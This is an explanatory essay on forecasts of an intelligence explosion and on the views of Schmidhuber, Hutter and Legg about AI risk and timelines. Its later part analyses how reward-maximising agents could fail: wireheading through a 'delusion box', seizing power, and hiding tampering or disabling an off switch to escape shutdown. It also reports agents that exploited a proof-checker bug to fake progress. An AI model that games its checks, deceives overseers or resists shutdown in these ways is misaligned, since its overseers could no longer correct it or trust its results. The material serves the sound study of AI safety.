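By 2026 researchers had enough data to discuss acceleration with measured growth rates. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware gives 1.5 times more computing per dollar each year, that spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would bring a 10-billion-fold increase. They describe four routes by which AI could go from human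 level to superintelligence:

| Route | How it would work | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers keep adding computing power, data and model size | How much ability each increase buys |
| New methods | Researchers extend or replace today's approach | Breakthroughs are nearly impossible to forecast |
| Collectives | Many human-level systems divide up work, as people do in companies and markets | How abilities emerge in large groups |
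| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up the research that produces better AI | Progress could explode, fizzle out or do anything in between |

The routes can reinforce one another. Only scaling has a record long enough to base forecasts on. Collectives could reach superintelligence even if no single system ever became much more capable than a person, because developers could run millions of copies. Recursive improvement is the route that could, at least in theory, produce hyperbolic growth. It can work through better code and chips, useful data that one generation of systems leaves for the next, or specialisation that frees resources for further growth.

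Genewein and colleagues also list seven possible bottlenecks, each with something that might ease it:

| Bottleneck | What might ease it |
|---|---|
| Good training data run out | Simulations and data that AI systems generate |
| Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
| Neural networks prove insufficient | New methods, which existing AI could help to find |
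| Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out | Cheaper, more efficient artificial researchers |
| AI can't form concepts beyond those people gave it | Large collectives, or learning directly from the world |
| Nobody can evaluate superhuman systems fast enough | AI that helps to create tests and judge results |
| Accidents, harm or public opposition lead to a deliberate slowdown | Competition between companies and between countries |

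The fourth bottleneck affects Solomonoff's model. Keeping up the historical growth in chip power takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If chip power doubled about 30 times over that period, the work needed for each doubling rose by roughly 10 per cent. Each interval in the model would then be 55 per cent as long as the last instead of 50 per cent, and the singularity would arrive after about 4.4 years instead of 4. If thinking is all that research needs, then research that gets harder at the historical rate would delay the singularity only slightly.

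But Genewein and colleagues point out that even very fast digital researchers must wait for experimental results, and that nobody can speed up chip manufacturing without limit. These delays are a more serious objection to hyperbolic growth, because faster thinking doesn't shorten them proportionally.

The fifth bottleneck, which Alexander Lerchner proposed, could lengthen the wait. He argues that systems trained on human writing inherit human concepts and may be unable to invent fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity. They suggest that AI's achievements so far, including proofs of new theorems, mostly explore concepts people had already supplied. If new concepts must come from contact with the physical world, the speed of chemical reactions and biological processes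 will limit the pace of discovery.

A self-improving system also needs a way to check whether it has improved. In one experiment, AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One found a bug in the proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and others copied the trick. A process that relied only on the checker would have counted this cheating as progress. Some agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

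Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, since growth in finite systems usually levels off well before a singularity. They also say that nobody knows when growth in AI research would level off, and that progress might keep accelerating for years.

### Schmidhuber's date of 2040

Schmidhuber has been more willing to name a date. His *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) starts with computing. The first mechanical calculator appeared in 1623, Charles Babbage's programmable design about two centuries later, the theory of computation and the first working programmable computers about a century after that, and the World Wide Web in 1990, half a century later. If the intervals keep halving, the next breakthroughs fall in about 2015 and 2027, and the series converges in 2040.

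He then found a similar pattern in the whole of human history, using lifetimes of 80 years:

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Development |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans begin to colonise the world from Africa |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing |
| 8 | AD 1400 | Printing in Europe, long sea voyages |
| 4 | 1720 | Start of the Industrial Revolution |
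| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers and the Web |

Schmidhuber's arithmetic is the same as Solomonoff's, but it rests on a pattern in a list of events, whereas Solomonoff's model has a mechanism, in which faster machines do faster research. Schmidhuber also had a good deal of choice in compiling the list. He allows an error of around 10 per cent on each date, which is about a thousand years for agriculture, and his full list includes printing twice, once for China and once for Europe.

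Schmidhuber raised the best objections himself. He would turn 77 in 2040 and admitted that he badly wanted to witness the event, so he might be noticing only the patterns that suited him. A historian in 1525 could have found a similar pattern. European printing began around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later and the Reformation followed after about another 24. Each gap was about half the last, so history should have converged around 1540. Perhaps people give as much space in memory to the last century as to the two centuries before it, and to the four before those. Important events would then seem to accelerate towards the present for observers in any period. The list fits this explanation as well as it fits a real acceleration, so it gives very little support to 2040. Hutter cites Schmidhuber's warning about selective data when he discusses Kurzweil's graphs of accelerating progress.

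### Why Schmidhuber thinks friendly AI can't be guaranteed

In 2011 a writer who was emailing experts about the dangers of AI asked Schmidhuber how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity. According to *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he replied, "Low for the next few months." He put the chance that an AI of human level or below would make itself massively superhuman within hours or days at "high for the next few decades". He also thought that attempts to ensure there would be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". His argument has four premises:

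1. Somebody will publish a practical recipe for self-improving AI that works with any goal.
2. Many users will give their AIs different goals, some of which will conflict with human ones.
3. Physics and the supply of resources will determine which goals help AIs to multiply and dominate.
4. The survivors will decide in hindsight which values were good, because only survivors promote their values.

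A reader agreed with much of this but was shocked that Schmidhuber hadn't drawn the obvious conclusion that anyone who finds such a recipe shouldn't publish it. The first premise assumes that publication is inevitable, but somebody decides whether to publish. Secrecy might only delay the recipe's spread, since others could rediscover it, but a delay is valuable if safety research is behind.

If we accept the first premise, the second is hard to dispute, because it requires only a few careless or hostile users among many. But it supports only the narrow conclusion that some dangerous AIs are unavoidable. People may still be able to make the most powerful AIs safe and use them to contain the rest.

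The third premise fits badly with Schmidhuber's forecast of a takeoff within days. Another reader noticed that he seemed to expect both very rapid self-improvement and a population of competing AIs. If two projects are a month apart and takeoff lasts three days, the first machine has almost four weeks as the only superintelligence and could stop the second from starting. If takeoff lasts ten years, a month's lead hardly matters and competition is plausible. Someone replied that the world is big, and that an AI without robots or other physical means might run into many practical obstacles. Those obstacles would make competition plausible only by making takeoff less decisive.

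Hutter largely shares the third premise. He expects that in a society of competing virtual agents, those that want resources will outgrow the others and will limit their hostility only when this benefits them. But he thinks lasting cooperation could replace competition if somebody could quickly stop those who broke the rules. This might mean a single world government, little privacy and much less individual freedom.

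The fourth premise may be a correct prediction of what survivors will say, but it gives no reason to agree with them. If a conqueror destroys every rival culture and then writes all the history books, readers will find only praise for the conquest, but that praise doesn't make the conquest any less cruel.

Readers also questioned the forecast of rapid takeoff. Schmidhuber based it mostly on his group's work, including the Gödel machine and Hutter's search method, which solves well-defined problems almost as fast as the best possible program, apart from a constant delay. Schmidhuber wrote that this constant is negligible for almost all imaginable problems. One reader replied that a constant can be impossibly large. A brute-force search through all programs of a million bits involves 2^1,000,000 candidates, a number with about 301,000 digits. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the delay matters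 for many real problems. If it does, the mathematical result is little help in predicting what will happen within a few decades.

Another participant gave a human-level AI on a supercomputer with an internet connection a 0.01 per cent chance of becoming superhuman within hours, and a 3 per cent chance within years. He argued that human ability also depends on culture, vision and skilful hands. He and Schmidhuber were both guessing, and the gap between their estimates shows how little evidence there was. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines of 2025 provide better evidence. They needed hundreds of hours of computing to make moderate gains, but systems that can retrain their own language models may improve at a different pace.

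Several readers suspected that experts are biased, tending to think that their own method will work within their careers and that if it fails, nothing else will work for a long time. Someone else replied that predictions should improve as researchers learn where the difficulties are.

### A universe that belongs to AIs

Schmidhuber is also calm for a reason unrelated to probabilities, which is that he considers it natural for AI to surpass humans. In its 2017 *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, Deutsche Telekom asked what he would tell people who feared that more intelligent robots would make better employees and even better bosses. He said he wasn't worried and nobody else had reason to be. He had been trying since the 1980s to build something that could replace him, and he regarded this as humanity's "natural next step". Humans would no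 longer be the summit of creation, a position he thought might not be desirable anyway. AIs would spread into space, where most resources are, and could eventually colonise the Milky Way in a way humans never could.

In interview quotations collected by organism.earth, Schmidhuber compares the rise of AI with the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago. He expects the near future to revolve around humans, but says that in the long run AIs will expand across the visible universe and people won't be able to follow.

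Humans are safe in Schmidhuber's scenario only if AIs leave the Earth alone, and his argument about resources doesn't show that they would. Most resources may be in space, but the Earth's are the closest, and a machine whose goal is to get as much as possible has a reason to take both. In Hutter's outward explosion, the expanding computers use up all the matter they can reach.

He does give AIs one reason to care about people, saying that AI scientists will be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation. But an AI with good records might not need living humans to study this, just as historians study ancient Rome without living Romans. Curiosity would protect people better if AIs could learn more from living humans than from archives, and if they valued that knowledge above the resources people use.

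### Hutter on people without work

In his 2012 paper, Hutter expects governments to stop paying his salary once a digital copy of him does the same research almost for free. He also predicts that life will lose value when it becomes cheap to copy. Someone with a backup from yesterday might take up a deadly sport, since the worst outcome would be losing a day. Society might then find it acceptable to pause, alter or delete individual minds, as people now do with software.

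In 2026 Hutter published *Job-Less Utopia*, a book about ordinary people and their incomes, which he describes as his first generally accessible book. He starts from the premise that AGI and robots will permanently separate economic output from human labour, and argues that governments can tax the much larger output to pay everyone a guaranteed income. The publisher's description, quoted in the forum thread *Job-Less Utopia Macroeconomics in the Age of AGI by Marcus Hutter*, lists thirteen theses. One is that trying to preserve full employment would create wasteful jobs, which Hutter wants to discourage with a "bullshit tax". Another is that the feared "crisis of meaning" among people without work is a passing product of our culture.

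The description also says that functioning democracies will correct themselves, because displaced workers will become a majority and vote for redistribution. A critical reviewer of *Job-Less Utopia* considers this the weakest part of the argument. Workers gained political power partly because they could strike. Hutter's book concedes that full automation removes this power, since a strike by people whose labour nobody needs harms only the strikers. The book suggests that the threat of revolt could restrain rulers, but admits that autonomous weapons would weaken that threat. It also points out that the United States government drew its revenue mainly from tariffs for 150 years without the country losing its democracy. The reviewer replies that those tariffs fell on trade that still depended on human work.

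The reviewer is right that votes alone are a fragile protection. An election transfers money only if the people who control the machines obey the result. Today they have practical reasons to obey, including their need for workers and soldiers, but automation removes many of these reasons. A democracy that set up strong institutions before that happened might still keep control, so the outcome may depend on how early redistribution comes.

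The book also avoids the hardest case in Hutter's earlier paper, in which independent superintelligences compete with humans for matter and energy. Governments can tax the owners of machines that follow instructions, but they would find it much harder to tax these superintelligences. A guaranteed income addresses unemployment, and it works only if people still control the machines.

### Is replacement a loss?

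Schmidhuber welcomes AI because he expects it to make the universe more complex. If that is what matters, a future in which humans live well on Earth is about as good as one in which they have died out, as long as equally brilliant machines spread across equally many galaxies in both. Most people would strongly prefer the future in which humans live well. Better forecasts wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept every prediction about what the machines will do.

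Hutter was more cautious in 2012. He asked whether there are any universal values that ought to survive, and suggested diversity, friendly AI, or the long-term survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe around it, without choosing between them. The last could be satisfied without humans, particularly since Hutter believes that any sufficiently intelligent system is conscious. If he is wrong, a galaxy full of unconscious machines would be worthless by this standard, though it could still be a triumph of complexity.

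Hutter also believes that uploading a human mind to a computer preserves the person's identity. On that view, outsiders whom the virtual world "converted" could survive as insiders, though someone who thinks an upload is only a copy would consider their conversion a mass killing.

Judging the future by its complexity, or by whether some conscious species survives, leaves out what happens to the people alive at the time. Someone could agree that machine successors would be valuable, even more valuable than humans, and still think it wrong to let them kill people or take away their say in the future. *Job-Less Utopia* is closer to this position than Schmidhuber is, because it judges automation by how well people would live with it.

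## Legg's 2008 case for preparing early, and his forecasts

Hutter and Schmidhuber asked where an intelligence explosion might lead. In the last chapter of his thesis, Legg asked whether anyone should be getting ready for one. He didn't try to prove that superintelligent machines would arrive, or to say when. He wanted to show that nobody could rule them out, and that this was reason enough to start work. Reduced to its steps, Legg's argument is:

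1. The brain is a machine, and it isn't the best machine possible.
2. There are several ways to build intelligent machines, and it isn't obvious that they will all fail.
3. If one of them worked, the effects on humanity would be immense.
4. People are slow to work out the ethics of a new technology, and usually do so after it has caused trouble.
5. So they should start preparing now, even if the probability of success is small.

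### Is the brain the best machine possible?

Many people outside the field believed that a machine could never surpass its creator, but Legg points to programs that learned to play backgammon and chess better than the researchers who wrote them. Others believe that humans have something extra, such as a non-physical consciousness. He calls this a form of vitalism, the old idea that living things contain a special force. He says scientists have often attributed a puzzle to God or magic, then been embarrassed when others found a physical explanation.

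The vitalists' poor record doesn't prove them wrong this time, but Legg's argument doesn't depend on everything he defends here. Someone who thinks consciousness is non-physical can still accept that an unconscious machine might outperform people, and Legg measures intelligence only by performance.

To show that the brain could be improved on, he compares its parts with computer hardware. He made the same comparison 17 years later in the podcast episode Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), with newer figures for the machines:

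| | Brain | Machine, 2008 | Machine, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 to 25 watts | 10 megawatts | 200 megawatts |
| Signals a second on one channel | 100 to a few hundred | 4 billion | 10 billion |
| Signal speed, metres a second | 30 to 75 | 300 million | 300 million |

The machine is ahead by factors of ten million or more in the 2025 figures. Engineers could waste 99.9 per cent of a ten-million-fold advantage and still have a 10,000-fold advantage.

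These figures compare components, though, and faster components don't necessarily produce better thinking. Legg admitted in 2011 that even the best possible algorithms might get steeply diminishing returns from extra computing power. The first premise still holds, because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had reached the limit of intelligence with a 1.4-kilogram organ that has to be carried around. But that premise allows for machines only slightly better than a person as well as vastly better ones, and we can't tell from the hardware figures which to expect.

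### Three routes to an intelligent machine

One route starts from theory, where researchers might find a way to scale AIXI down or discover an elegant algorithm that efficiently predicts many kinds of sequence. Attempts such as AIXItl and the Gödel machine had fallen far short, but Legg named four other techniques that might suddenly advance, including artificial neural networks. He saw no way to estimate the odds of a breakthrough.

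A second route is to simulate the brain. Engineers would have to reproduce the neurons and connect them correctly, but they could do this without understanding how a mind emerges from them. Legg thought the task was smaller than it looks because the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles perception, language and planning, has much the same six-layer structure throughout. In one experiment, researchers rewired a newborn ferret's brain so that its visual cortex received signals from the ears, and that region learned to process sound. If the whole neocortex uses one learning method, researchers need to work out only that method.

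Legg estimated the required computing power from the size of the human cortex, which has about 10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. Neurons can fire about 100 times a second, so he multiplied 10¹⁴ by 100 to get 10¹⁶ operations a second. The fastest computer of 2008 managed 10¹⁵, and engineers were already designing machines ten times faster. If the estimate was 100 times too low, Legg wrote, the wait for a powerful enough computer would be ten years, which implies that computing power doubles about every 18 months. At that rate, an estimate 10,000 times too low would mean a wait of 20 years, so even a huge error changes the date only modestly as long as the growth continues.

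Another of his examples suggests that the longer wait was more realistic. IBM researchers had simulated a cortex on the scale of a mouse's, with 50 billion synapses, at a seventh of real speed. A human cortex has 2,000 times as many synapses, so running one in real time would take roughly 14,000 times the computing power IBM used. If computing power doubled every 18 months, that increase would take about 21 years, or less if somebody paid for a much bigger machine. Researchers would also need to know what to run on it, since the IBM model produced brain-like waves but came nowhere near behaving like a mouse.

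The third route is artificial evolution. Natural evolution took about 3 billion years to get from single cells to multicellular life, but Legg pointed out that programmers could skip this stage by giving their agents a virtual body. They could also select directly for intelligence, perhaps using his own measure, whereas nature selects for the spread of genes. He acknowledged that a population tends to collapse into near-copies of its fittest member, and that a misleading score can make an easy problem almost unsolvable. Computing power might also fall short, even if volunteers around the world donated spare time on their machines.

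His best evidence for this route is that evolution has already produced human intelligence. This is weaker than it sounds, because even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced intelligence on their own planet.

Legg's second premise requires only that one route might work. If each of the three routes had an independent 5 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 14 per cent. But they aren't independent, because brain simulation and evolution both depend on computers getting much faster, and a theoretical breakthrough might too.

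The most capable systems today came from neural networks, which Legg mentions briefly in his thesis. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he nevertheless called what had happened "very aligned" with his thesis, because language models, like AIXI, are built around sequence prediction. But engineers didn't build these models by scaling AIXI down. The second premise holds up better than any of his guesses about particular routes because it didn't depend on predicting which route would succeed.

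### Power and intention

Legg writes that humans dominate life on Earth through intelligence, so a machine with much more of it would be an enormous source of power. He thinks somebody will "for sure" build a larger machine soon after the first credible demonstration, and that this would start Good's intelligence explosion. This is the most confident claim in the chapter. The third premise doesn't depend on an explosion, though, because machines that could do most human mental work would transform the economy even if they never improved again.

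Legg mentions both "unprecedented wealth" and "some kind of a nightmare scenario" as possible effects, but he doesn't describe the nightmare or how it would come about. On the last page he quotes Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt and replies that power is neither good nor evil in itself but "amplifies intention".

Legg doesn't say whose intention the machine would amplify. If a dictator and a charity each own an obedient superintelligence, the machines amplify their owners' intentions, and the danger depends on who the owners are. If the intention is the machine's own, we need some reason to expect its goals to conflict with ours, and Legg gives none when he discusses the danger. He says that such a machine could achieve a vast range of goals, but we can't infer from this which goals it will have. The slogan also leaves out the case in which a machine faithfully pursues a goal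 that its designers specified badly, so that nobody intends the harm. Other researchers in universal AI have since described specific ways a reward maximiser can go wrong, and Legg would have needed something of that kind to show that disaster is likely.

The potential size of the effects may be enough to justify a call to prepare. Preparation could help people secure the benefits as well as avoid the harm.

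### Does a small probability suffice?

Legg says it would be "only prudent" to prepare if there is even a small probability of intelligent machines in the foreseeable future. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the probability is 5 per cent, that if the machines arrive there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and that early preparation would remove a tenth of that danger. Preparation then lowers the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 2,000. With about 7 billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 3.5 million lives, far more than the money needed to pay a few hundred researchers could be expected to save if spent elsewhere.

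Such calculations can justify preparing for almost any imagined threat if the stakes are high enough. Someone could invent a threat with a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying a trillion future lives and demand money on the same grounds. Legg's case is better because he gives reasons for thinking the probability isn't tiny. But the calculation also depends on its last factor, one tenth, and he says little about what preparation would involve or how much good it would do. If preparation made matters worse by the same amount, the expected benefit would become an expected loss.

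He raised that possibility himself in 2011. He said that more money for reducing the risk might backfire, and that wider awareness was a "double edged sword", because governments and large companies might secretly panic and start an arms race.

Even if the probability is small, when to begin preparing depends on the fourth premise. If preparation takes 20 years and the signs of success appear ten years ahead, anyone who waits for the signs will be ten years late. As evidence that ethics is slow, Legg notes that people debated racial and gender equality for centuries and that much of the world still hasn't accepted either. These comparisons are odd, since many people had an interest in keeping inequality, whereas nobody gains from human extinction. But the companies and countries that hope to profit from powerful AI have an interest in playing down its risks, so the delay could be long for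 a similar reason.

Legg's own later remarks raise a more awkward objection. Asked in 2011 whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, he called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so an abstract analysis of its safety would be "very shaky". He allowed that some theoretical questions were already worth studying. Researchers can also learn about a class of designs without building its most powerful member, much as engineers test a model of a bridge. His 2011 position is therefore compatible with the thesis, but it leaves less that researchers can usefully do early than the thesis suggests.

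### The 2011 interview on extinction

The writer who emailed Schmidhuber in 2011 also asked Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind the year before, much the same questions. One question was what probability Legg gave to "negative/extremely negative consequences as a result of badly done AI". The writer defined "negative" as human extinction and "extremely negative" as human suffering.

Legg replied that it depended on the definitions. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would probably play a part, but he saw a big difference between extinction within a year of human-level AI and extinction within a million years. He put the chance of the first at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He considered prolonged suffering quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it "pretty efficiently"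 and he didn't expect anyone to design one to maximise suffering.

His range applies only if the AI is badly done, as the question specified. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of that would put the overall risk at between 1 and 10 per cent. The range is so wide that it mostly reflects ignorance, as Legg himself said.

Journalists who retold the interview left out most of this. *Google Has An Internal Committee To Discuss Its Fears* reported that Legg thought his team's work "could be what finishes off the human race". Legg had said nothing about his team's work in the interview, and the article omitted his contrast between one year and a million. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, which summarises a 2017 profile, includes the contrast but stops just before the two percentages.

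The writer also asked whether AI was a greater danger than other threats to human existence, such as advanced nanotechnology. "It's my number 1 risk for this century," Legg answered, with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. The question included a note to assume that nobody did anything to reduce the risks, and Legg could rank AI first on that basis and still think disaster unlikely.

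Legg was less confident than Schmidhuber about how fast self-improvement would be. Schmidhuber thought a takeoff within hours or days quite likely. Legg expected the team that understood the first human-level machine to scale it up before it began improving itself. After that, he thought progress "could be very fast, could be impossible".

### Can a machine reason its way to good behaviour?

Legg's thesis left open what goals a powerful machine would have, and his later statements come closer to addressing that question. He told Patel that containing a highly capable system was probably not a winning strategy, so developers would have to make it thoroughly ethical from the start. His model is a person facing a hard moral decision, who calms down, lists the options, predicts the result of each and judges those results against their values. An AI could do the same in explicit steps, with people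 checking its reasoning.

Patel objected that people usually worry that a machine won't care about the effects we care about, not that it will fail to predict the effects of its actions. He said that a model that has read Mao understands Maoist ethics too, and asked what would make it follow the ethics we choose. Legg answered that developers must specify the principles and then keep checking that the system applies them. Patel asked whether rewarding good behaviour might train the system to deceive. Legg agreed that this was risky and thought it safer to check the system's reasoning.

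So his solution works only if the reasoning that people read is the reasoning that produces the action. A machine that wrote down an admirable argument but acted for other reasons would pass the checks. Legg acknowledged this on the Google DeepMind podcast and called for tools to look inside the system as well. The advantage of his approach is that better reasoning should make an AI both more capable and better at ethical analysis, but better reasoning would help a machine with bad goals just as much.

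Legg was fairly optimistic. In 2023 he told TIME there was a 70 per cent chance that researchers would have solved the problem of keeping powerful AI to its creators' intentions by 2028. He gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by then. If the two were independent, the chance of having AGI by 2028 without a solution would be 15 per cent. They probably aren't independent, but together his figures are less reassuring than the 70 per cent alone.

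By 2025 Legg had extended his call for early preparation beyond safety. He told the heads of leading British universities that every department should study what AGI would mean for its subject, and he thought "nowhere near enough people" were doing so.

### A 50 per cent chance by 2028

In the thesis, Legg argued from a small probability so that readers wouldn't have to share his forecast, though his own estimate was much higher. He told Patel that he formed his view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book convinced him that computing power and the amount of data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms able to use both would become more valuable, so people would look harder for them, and each success would attract more investment. He estimated that in the 2020s developers could start training models on more data than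 a person takes in over a lifetime.

That last prediction came true. But it gives a date for only one of the conditions for AGI, and Legg's account doesn't show how he got from there to 2028 rather than 2040. He said he wouldn't be surprised to miss the date, since research often runs into unexpected problems.

At the end of 2011, in a blog post that Patel quotes, Legg gave the forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, barring something like a nuclear war. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell curve. The waiting time itself can't be negative, but it has a long tail of late dates. Three different "middles" result:

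- The mode is the single most likely date.
- The median is the date with equal chances of arrival before and after it.
- The mean is the average of all the dates, weighted by probability.

Late dates raise the mean but hardly affect the median. Suppose there are five equally likely waits, of 10, 12, 15, 18 and 25 years. The median is 15 and the mean is 16. If the longest wait is 45 years instead of 25, the mean rises to 20 and the median is still 15.

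For a log-normal distribution, the median is the cube root of mode × mean × mean. Counting from the start of 2012, Legg's mode is 13 years away and his mean is 16, so the median is the cube root of 13 × 16 × 16, or about 14.9 years. His forecast therefore implies a 50 per cent chance of AGI by around the start of 2027 and about a 57 per cent chance before 2028.

"A 50 per cent chance by 2028" therefore doesn't quite match this distribution, but it is Legg's own estimate, not a journalist's mistake. In the 2011 interview, he gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the years by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. The log-normal curve reaches 90 per cent in about 2036 rather than 2050. Legg evidently held a firmer view about the late 2020s than about how long a delay might last.

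Most experts dismissed the forecast for years. Legg told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, had thought he was "pretty crazy". In 2023 both changed their minds and predicted human-level AI within five to 20 years.

### From proto-AGI to "Minimal AGI"

In the 2011 post, Legg also made a shorter-term prediction. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

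By the deadline, researchers had rudimentary learned versions of each ability, but in separate systems. The nearest match was DeepMind's Gato, a single network from 2022 that handled images, text, video games and the control of a robot arm. It came more than two years late and didn't process sound. Legg predicted that he would see such a system, so the prediction failed, even if someone could perhaps have built one by 2019 with enough effort. It missed by a small margin for a forecast that he made before the boom in neural networks.

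His main forecast is harder to check because "human level" is vague, as he said himself in 2011. He now distinguishes "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do, from "full AGI", which covers everything human minds can achieve, including new theories of physics and great symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Readers who miss the word "minimal" in The Decoder's headline, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, could expect full AGI several years before Legg does.

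On the Google DeepMind podcast, Legg proposed a two-stage test for minimal AGI. The system first attempts thousands of tasks on which researchers know how people typically perform, and it fails the test if it fails any of them. Then a team with full access to the system's inner workings spends a month or more looking for an ordinary mental task that the system can't do. If they find none, it passes.

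This standard is stricter than the word "minimal" suggests. A system with a 99.9 per cent chance of passing each of 1,000 independent tasks would pass them all only 37 per cent of the time. Most people would fail too, since hardly anyone is at least typical at everything. In December 2025 Legg thought that AI systems were already far better than people at languages and general knowledge but still poor at learning new skills over time and at visual reasoning. For instance, perspective could mislead them when they were asked which of two cars in a picture was bigger.

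He also said then that he gave minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028, the same figure as in the 2011 interview.

Keeping the figure at 50 per cent made the forecast bolder, because much less time was left. About 43 per cent of the probability in Legg's 2011 distribution fell before December 2025. Since minimal AGI hadn't arrived by then, the same distribution implied only about a 25 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2028. Legg presumably still said 50 per cent because of the progress he had seen AI systems make since 2011.

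## How a universal reward maximiser could go wrong

Legg wrote in 2008 of a possible "nightmare scenario" but did not describe how it would happen. Researchers who study AIXI and related agents have since worked out four ways a reward maximiser could fail, none of which requires a malicious designer.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | The agent obtains reward by tampering with its source or signal instead of doing the task | Mostly informal arguments about ideal agents |
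| Seizing power | The agent takes control of people and resources so that nobody can interrupt its reward | An informal argument from six assumptions |
| Fatal exploration | To be sure of learning the best behaviour, the agent tries actions it can't undo | Theorems |
| Missing self-model | The agent misjudges dangers to itself because it isn't part of the world it models | Theorems about death, and more recent formal work on other kinds of damage |

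These failures can occur separately. An agent that wireheads and does nothing else is useless but harmless, and an agent can destroy itself by exploring without ever tampering with its reward signal.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring at IDSIA and Laurent Orseau in Paris studied wireheading by imagining a "delusion box" between the world and an agent's sensors. In each cycle the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent receives the result. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent may replace it with one that always reports a reward of 1. The box represents anything within the agent's reach that alters its inputs, including the hardware that issues its reward.

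Ring and Orseau compared four agents that plan as AIXI does but have different aims:

- **The reinforcement-learning agent** maximises reward, so it sets its reward to 1. It can leave its other observations alone and still see the world accurately.
- **The goal-seeking agent** succeeds when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and sooner is better. It uses the box if faking the observations is quicker than doing the work.
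- **The prediction-seeking agent** scores a point for each input it predicts correctly. It uses the box to replace the complicated world with something monotonous.
- **The knowledge-seeking agent** tries to rule out as many theories about its environment as possible. It doesn't keep using the box, because it learns almost nothing from a signal it wrote itself.

The reinforcement-learning agent can prefer using the box without being certain that it exists. Suppose the box exists with probability P, and honest work earns an average of 0.8 a step if it does. Using the box is worth at least P. Working honestly is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P), which assumes that honest work earns the full reward of 1 if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 5/6, or about 83 per cent.

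Ring and Orseau call their conclusions "statements" supported by "arguments" because they could not rigorously prove all of them. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to discover the box, but AIXI might not find it, because a discouraging prior can stop it from exploring. According to *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

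A reward maximiser could tamper with its reward signal even if it kept its original goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the ability to rewrite itself is harmless if and only if an agent foresees the effects of doing so and judges them by its present utility function. A reward maximiser that met both conditions could still tamper with its signal, as could a Gödel machine that counts reward signals. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* therefore recommends calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead.

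### When does tampering pay?

Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.8 per step. Tampering yields nothing for three steps, while the agent gains access to the reward signal, and 1 per step after that. Over a horizon of H steps, honest work yields a total of 0.8H and tampering yields H − 3.

| Horizon in steps | Honest work | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 15 | 12 | 12 |
| 20 | 16 | 17 |
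| 100 | 80 | 97 |

The agent gets more reward by tampering once its horizon exceeds 15 steps. It could therefore behave perfectly in short tests and tamper when its designers give it a longer job, even though its goal and knowledge are the same in both. If the agent discounts future reward instead of having a fixed horizon, it gets more by tampering when the discount factor is above about 0.93.

If an attempt at tampering may fail, whether it is worthwhile depends on what the agent loses by failing. Suppose a failed attempt wastes three steps, after which the agent goes back to earning reward without tampering. With a 50 per cent chance of success, tampering is worthwhile if the horizon is longer than 27 steps. With a 10 per cent chance, the horizon must be longer than 123 steps, so even a very unpromising attempt is worthwhile if the horizon is long enough.

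If people switch the agent off after a failed attempt, tampering is worthwhile for it only if the chance of success is above 80 per cent, however long the horizon is. The threat of shutdown can therefore deter an agent that people would probably catch. It also gives the agent a reason to improve its chances first, by hiding what it is doing or disabling the off switch.

### The box and the camera

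Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, worked with Hutter and the Oxford researcher Michael Osborne to develop this last point into an argument about human survival. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), they argue that an agent can never tell whether its reward is information about something people want or is itself the goal.

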